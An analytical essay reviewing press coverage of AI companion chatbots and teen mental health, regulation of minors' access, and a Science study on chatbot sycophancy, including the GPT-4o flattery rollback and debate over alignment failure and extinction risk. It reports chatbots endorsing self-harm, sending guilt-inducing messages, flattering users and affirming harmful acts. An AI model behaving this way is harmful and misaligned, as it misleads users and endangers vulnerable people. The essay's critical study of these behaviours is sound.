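Scientific American does not appear to have published its own report on the Setzer case, but two articles mention it briefly. One is Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, which David Adam wrote for *Nature* and first appeared two weeks before Conway's ruling. Adam says that Setzer had been talking to a Character.AI bot and that his mother had sued. He also reports that the company declined to discuss the lawsuit but listed new features, including a separate version for teenagers, notices about time spent and clearer disclaimers.

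The other is a guest essay, *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?*, by Elizabeth Englander, a psychologist at Bridgewater State University who studies bullying. She gives the Setzer and Texas suits one sentence each and presents both as allegations. Neither writer mentions Google or the free speech argument, so their readers would learn that a lawsuit existed but little about what the court had to decide.

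### What the studies of companion bots found

Adam's main subject is research, and he covers five studies. None focused on teenagers.

When the companion app Soulmate was about to close in 2023, Jaime Banks of Syracuse University got ethics approval within about a day and asked its users how they felt. Dozens contacted her, many of them in deep grief. They knew the bot was not a person, but she paraphrased their view as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Many had started using the app because of loss or isolation. The interviews show that such attachments can be strong, but not how common they are, because people who barely missed their companion had little reason to answer her.

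Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and her colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which Replika users discussed mental health. Many users said the app made them feel less alone, and some preferred it to their friends because it listened without judging. But in two posts, users had asked the bot whether they should harm or kill themselves, and it had said yes. Replika did not yet run on a modern LLM, so those replies are poor evidence about current bots. Her finding that some users felt guilty when the bot told them it was lonely may be more relevant to current bots. Two minutes after Claire Boine, a law researcher, downloaded Replika, it sent her a message that said "I miss you" and offered a selfie.

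In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users of companion bots, 15 percent used them every day and 42 percent a few times a week. More than 90 percent said their sessions lasted under an hour. Only 12 percent were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14 percent used them to discuss personal issues and mental health.

The same lab ran a randomized trial with OpenAI in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Few of them had emotional conversations with it, but the heaviest users were lonelier and socialized less. Although the trial was randomized, this last result is only a correlation, and lonely people may have chosen to use ChatGPT more.

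Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, designed a trial to avoid this problem. She asked dozens of people who had never used a companion bot to try one for three weeks, and compared them with people who used word-puzzle apps. As of May 2025, with the trial still running, she had found no sign of dependence. The effect on social health was "neutral to quite-positive", and self-esteem rose. Of the five, this trial has the best design for showing cause, and its interim results don't support the idea that companion bots harm most people who try them. But Setzer used Character.AI for ten months, not three weeks, and people who have to be asked to try a companion bot are probably not those most at risk.

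### Teenagers' own use

Scientific American's staff report *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* covered a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. The survey found that 64 percent had used a chatbot and more than a quarter did so daily. ChatGPT was the most used, at 59 percent, compared with 23 percent for Google's Gemini.

Englander cites a higher figure from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. Teenagers who have used companions cannot outnumber those who have used any kind of chatbot, so the two surveys must have sampled teenagers or defined their terms differently. Englander reports that a smaller share in the same survey, 33 percent, had an AI friend.

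*AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (ASU News, 2026) describes a study that may provide better evidence about teenagers. Researchers are recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months, using data from their phones. Drexel University (2026) reports that some teenagers worry that their own attachment to companion bots is becoming unhealthy.

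### Will they be all right?

Englander ends her essay by saying that teenagers "likely will be all right". She advises parents to stay interested, explain why the apps exist, and remind children that arguments and boredom are part of what friends teach them. Her main evidence is a survey of 642 older teenagers, only 3 percent of whom had ever had a significant problem online. But the survey was done in 2022, before most of them could have used an LLM companion, and it asked about online life in general. Three percent of all teenagers would also be a very large number of people. She may well be right about the typical teenager, but that would not show that the product is safe for the most vulnerable ones.

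A psychologist who served on an APA advisory panel is less willing to leave protecting teenagers to their parents. "It's not a fair fight," the psychologist writes in *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, another guest essay in Scientific American. Technology companies usually build for adults and add protections for children years later. The psychologist wants them to design for teenagers from the start, with fewer features that prolong use, easy ways to report a disturbing conversation, and regular reminders of what a chatbot cannot do. The essay also cites the Common Sense survey, which found that 19 percent of the teenagers who had used companions spent at least as much time with them as with their real friends. Most of the others presumably spent more time with friends, which fits Englander's view of the typical teenager.

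The two essays overlap a good deal, since the panelist also tells parents to talk to their children and Englander also worries about isolated children. But the panelist's case is stronger. On Garcia's account, her family did much of what Englander recommends. They noticed the change in their son, sought professional help and restricted his phone, but still did not know what the app was. Such secrecy seems to be common. UMass Chan Medical School cites a study in which 63 percent of the teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

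### Rules for minors

Garcia asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, and to forbid romantic or sensual chat with children. She also wanted parents to have access to their children's data. She said Character Technologies had called her son's last messages a trade secret and would not let her read them.

The states moved first. California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion bots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexual content and remind the user every three hours that the bot is not human. New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill to ban companies from offering companion bots to anyone under 18. Each violation would cost up to $25,000, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion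 Chatbots for Kids* (2026). By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws of some kind that year, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science.

In October 2025, U.S. senators from both parties proposed a national ban on companion bots for minors. Later bills were milder, including one from July 2026 that would require parental safeguards and stop bots from having romantic conversations with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House passed a broader children's online safety package in June 2026. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

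Opponents of a ban say it would take away something useful. Ambrose argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media, including blanket bans and age verification. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The academics who ran the 300-teenager study worry about companion bots, but they also say AI can help adolescents who have trouble reaching other support, such as those in rural areas. But Common Sense Media tested several companion bots with Stanford experts and concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use them.

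Any age limit also needs a way to tell who is under age. A company can ask for a birth date, which a child can easily fake. It can estimate age from a user's behavior, which will misclassify some people. Or it can demand identification, but then adults also have to hand over a driver's license before they can talk to a bot. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how Character.AI would determine users' ages as soon as the company announced its own ban.

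JCOTS found documented harm among adults as well as minors and recommends design rules that would protect everyone from the most extreme harms. A company could follow such rules without checking anyone's age. JCOTS also concluded that it makes little sense for policy to distinguish companion bots from other chatbots that people use for company. A ban on only the products sold as companions would not have protected Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. Most teenagers in the Pew survey had used it too. Companies are now lobbying states over this distinction. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported in September that they were trying to shape the laws to exempt some of their key products.

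## Flattering advice, and the debate over long-term AI risk

The reports of delusions and suicides involve people in serious trouble. In March 2026 Allison Parshall, who had interviewed Wright the year before, wrote about a milder and much more common situation, in which people ask a chatbot who was right in an argument. In one survey, nearly half of respondents under 30 said they had asked AI for relationship advice. Parshall's Scientific American article, *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, covers a paper published in *Science* the same day by the Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Cheng's team studied advice about quarrels and everyday problems, not delusions. Parshall mentions delusions in a single sentence.

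### How often the models took the user's side

Cheng's team tested 11 models between March and August 2025. Four were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other seven were models that anyone can download, three from Meta, two from Mistral, and one each from DeepSeek and Qwen. The team used three sets of questions:

- 3,027 requests for advice, each paired with a reply from a Reddit user or a newspaper-style advice columnist;
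- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask if they were at fault, all of them cases where the top-voted reply said yes;
- 6,560 sentences describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The models sided with the Reddit posters 51 percent of the time. One poster had left bags of trash hanging from a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Parshall writes that the models endorsed these posters "implicitly or explicitly", but in this test they could only give a verdict for or against. When the team let them write freely, they sided with the poster 56 percent of the time.

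The models endorsed an average of 47 percent of the harmful acts, ranging from 22 percent for Qwen to 71 percent for DeepSeek. Many of the sentences describing these acts were taken from longer posts, so the models had little context for judging them.

### What "49 percent" means

Parshall's article opens with the claim that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view. The paper's wording is nearly the same. The figures behind the claim are differences in percentage points, but most readers will take it as a relative difference.

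An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives each model's rate of endorsing the user's action in response to requests for advice. Among replies that took a clear position, humans endorsed the action 39 percent of the time and the models, on average, 87 percent. Both the paper and Parshall describe this 48-point gap as 48 percent more, but 87 is about 123 percent more than 39. An increase of 48 percent would have put the models' rate at only about 58 percent.

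Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they averaged their results to get 49. But the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so any average that includes those posts must be in percentage points. The magazine therefore made the finding sound smaller than it was. On ordinary requests for advice, the models were more than twice as likely as people to approve.

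These rates, however, count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. Depending on the model, 57 to 86 percent of replies to the advice requests did neither. When Cheng and colleagues counted clear approval as a share of all replies, Qwen and the smaller Mistral model fell below the human rate, while the other nine models stayed above it.

### What flattery did to people

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, having registered its plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or told them they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own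 for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

Participants then rated themselves on seven-point scales. The table shows how far the flattered group's average differed from the criticized group's:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
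| Imagined conflict, author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Making amends included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behavior. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of such letters, 75 percent of the criticized group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of the flattered group.

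In the first and third experiments, people rated themselves about 13 percent more likely to return to the flattering model with similar questions, and they trusted it more. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. That finding is discouraging for laws that rely on reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

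Parshall calls the results "striking" but doesn't say how large the effects were. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments, where willingness to make amends fell by half a point on a seven-point scale.

The bigger problem is that the experiments compared a bot that always approves with one that always disapproves, so they can't show how much of the difference flattery caused. Parshall describes the disapproving models as ones that "gave it to them straight", but the researchers had told the critical model in the live chat to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had also deliberately chosen ambiguous conflicts, so some of those users were probably in the right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and say that users often took neutral replies as approval.

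### The outside experts and the proposed audits

Parshall quotes four researchers who didn't take part in the study, and all of them are worried. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote a commentary that *Science* published alongside it. She argues that people learn to get along with others through the unpleasant experience of being told they are wrong, which a flattering bot removes. Katherine Atwell of Northeastern University fears that people will turn to chatbots instead of talking to anyone. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, says that flattery deprives people of the truth, and that it does more damage coming from a computer because users consider computers objective. The second experiment partly supports him, since flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

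Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University points out the study's most obvious limit, its short chats. In her own research, sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone talks to a model. She also cites a study that found models' moral judgments "fragile" because changing the pronouns or tone of a Reddit post could reverse the verdict. (This is probably *The fragility of moral judgment in large language models*, which *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) lists as a 2026 conference paper.) Calacci concludes that Cheng's figures are "a bit of a floor". Her finding about long chats supports that conclusion, but the fragility doesn't, because a change of wording could make a verdict harsher as well as kinder.

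Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require "behavioral audits" before a company releases a model. An auditor would ask the model questions like theirs and measure how often it takes the user's side. This seems feasible, since the questions and the scoring method already exist. But a low score can't be the only goal, because the critical bot from the live chat would score extremely low and still be a terrible adviser. An audit would also need cases where the user is right, and conversations much longer than eight turns.

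### Where the flattery comes from

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Parshall quotes OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company admitted that the model had been "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how training made the model more sycophantic.

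The model writes several answers to a prompt, and reward signals score them. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each gets. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

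The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't be the whole explanation, however. Cheng's team tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before this update, and it already endorsed the user in 91 percent of its clear replies to requests for advice.

Wright's explanation was that companies build chatbots to hold people's attention. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a similar comparison with social media in a radio report on Cheng's study from WYSU (2026). The GPT-4o episode offers some support for this view. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company tested several candidate versions on users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH,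 and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH, an update to the chatbot, seemed off. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's own account conflicts with this, saying that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. OpenAI then restored the previous version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as "too sycophant-y".

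People both preferred HH and returned to it more often, so the episode can't show whether flattery comes from optimizing for ratings or for return visits. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on people's ratings of single answers and another on whether people came back the next day, then comparing how much each one flatters. To judge a company's motives, they would need its records of cases where the two measures conflicted, such as a version that users rated higher but opened less often.

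The evidence so far suggests that preference training is enough to produce flattery. Some of the downloadable models in Cheng's study endorsed users as often as OpenAI's did, even though developers gain little when strangers chat for hours with downloaded copies. Flattery may not even require training on ratings. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that when Oxford researchers retrained five models to sound warmer, the warm versions agreed more with users' false beliefs.

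Wright's explanation better accounts for why the problem lasts. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI had introduced the less flattering GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. That goal makes flattery harder to give up, even though it doesn't require it.

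### How 2026 models score

Newer models have given mixed results. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to check about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people had asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of all the conversations, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The overall rate rose from 9 to 18 percent when the user pushed back. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems that imitated this pressure. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved on other topics too. But the grader was itself a Claude model, and Anthropic says it can't be sure that the new training caused the improvement.

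A Chinese state research institute tested 26 models in the third quarter of 2026 and found that they gave in to the user 9.4 percent of the time on average, according to *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), a news report on the Sina portal (新浪网). The worst model gave in 25.5 percent of the time, while the 11 best stayed below 5 percent.

These rates are far lower than the 87 percent in Cheng's study, which counted every clear endorsement, including deserved ones. Anthropic counted only excessive agreement or praise, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

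Two other reports from November 2026 are less encouraging. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users objected. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article, reports that Stanford researchers repeated tests of 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. Targeted training may well reduce sycophancy, but other improvements in models have not eliminated it.

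### Is flattery an alignment failure?

People who worry about the long-term risks of AI often call sycophancy an alignment failure, meaning that an AI system does something other than what its makers or users would want on reflection. Scientific American's mental health articles don't use the term or mention existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

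There is a good case for the label. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but it trained the model on a stand-in for what it wanted, and the model learned to satisfy the stand-in. The company missed the problem in testing and found out from the public. Researchers had also predicted this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a 2021 warning about "sycophant models" from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She argued that training an AI on human approval could produce one that pursues approval for its own sake, and that a capable enough one might deceive people to get it.

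The case against starts with OpenAI releasing HH despite its staff's doubts, which looks more like a bad business decision than a machine escaping anyone's control. Users also got what they preferred, at least in the moment, and Cheng and colleagues themselves write of sycophancy's "apparent alignment with user preferences". OpenAI then withdrew the update within days. The disaster that Cotra and others fear involves a system that hides its aims or resists correction, and GPT-4o did neither.

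The label seems right to me only in its narrow sense. Flattery fits the definition because few people who ask for advice would, on reflection, want a bot that always agrees with them. It shows that a company can train a widely used product toward the wrong target without noticing. But it is very weak evidence about whether a future AI would try to take power, and the mental health cases don't make extinction more likely.

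### The magazine's articles on extinction

Scientific American has covered existential risk separately, and three of its best-known articles on the subject are opinion pieces by outside authors. In May 2023, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, argued in *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous—Whether It's Conscious or Not* that AI could soon improve itself so quickly that people would lose control of it.

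That August the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took the opposite side in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, arguing that attention should go to existing harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, described his team's work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team looked at nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that an AI would find it extremely hard to kill everyone, but that nobody could rule it out. Vermeer's article is based on research, but the research is his own team's, so it isn't independent reporting either.

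Bender and Hanna's argument matters most for the mental health stories, because a chatbot that encourages a delusion is a present harm. If talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms, the two kinds of coverage compete for readers' concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 *PNAS* paper by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, tested this in three preregistered experiments. In these, 10,800 people in the US and Britain saw headlines about AI catastrophes, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout.

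This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of risk. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read some headlines, not how legislators spend their time or where research money goes. Both legislative time and research money are harder to expand than the number of risks a reader can worry about.

### How the press covers chatbots and mental health

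Coverage of present harms can mislead people too. Alexandre Hudon, a psychiatrist at the University of Montreal, and his team analyzed 71 news articles from around the world about 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots. He explains in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* that suicide made up more than half of the cases whose severity was clear, followed by psychiatric hospitalization. Reporters often wrote that AI had contributed to or caused the crisis, but they cited formal clinical or police records for only one case. They were inconsistent about mentioning other possible causes, such as earlier mental illness or drug use.

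Scientific American mostly avoids this problem because its articles are more about studies and experts than individual tragedies, but Feehly's article on delusions relied on Morrin's 17 cases from the news. Parshall's article does better because Cheng's team recruited participants without looking for people whom a chatbot had harmed.
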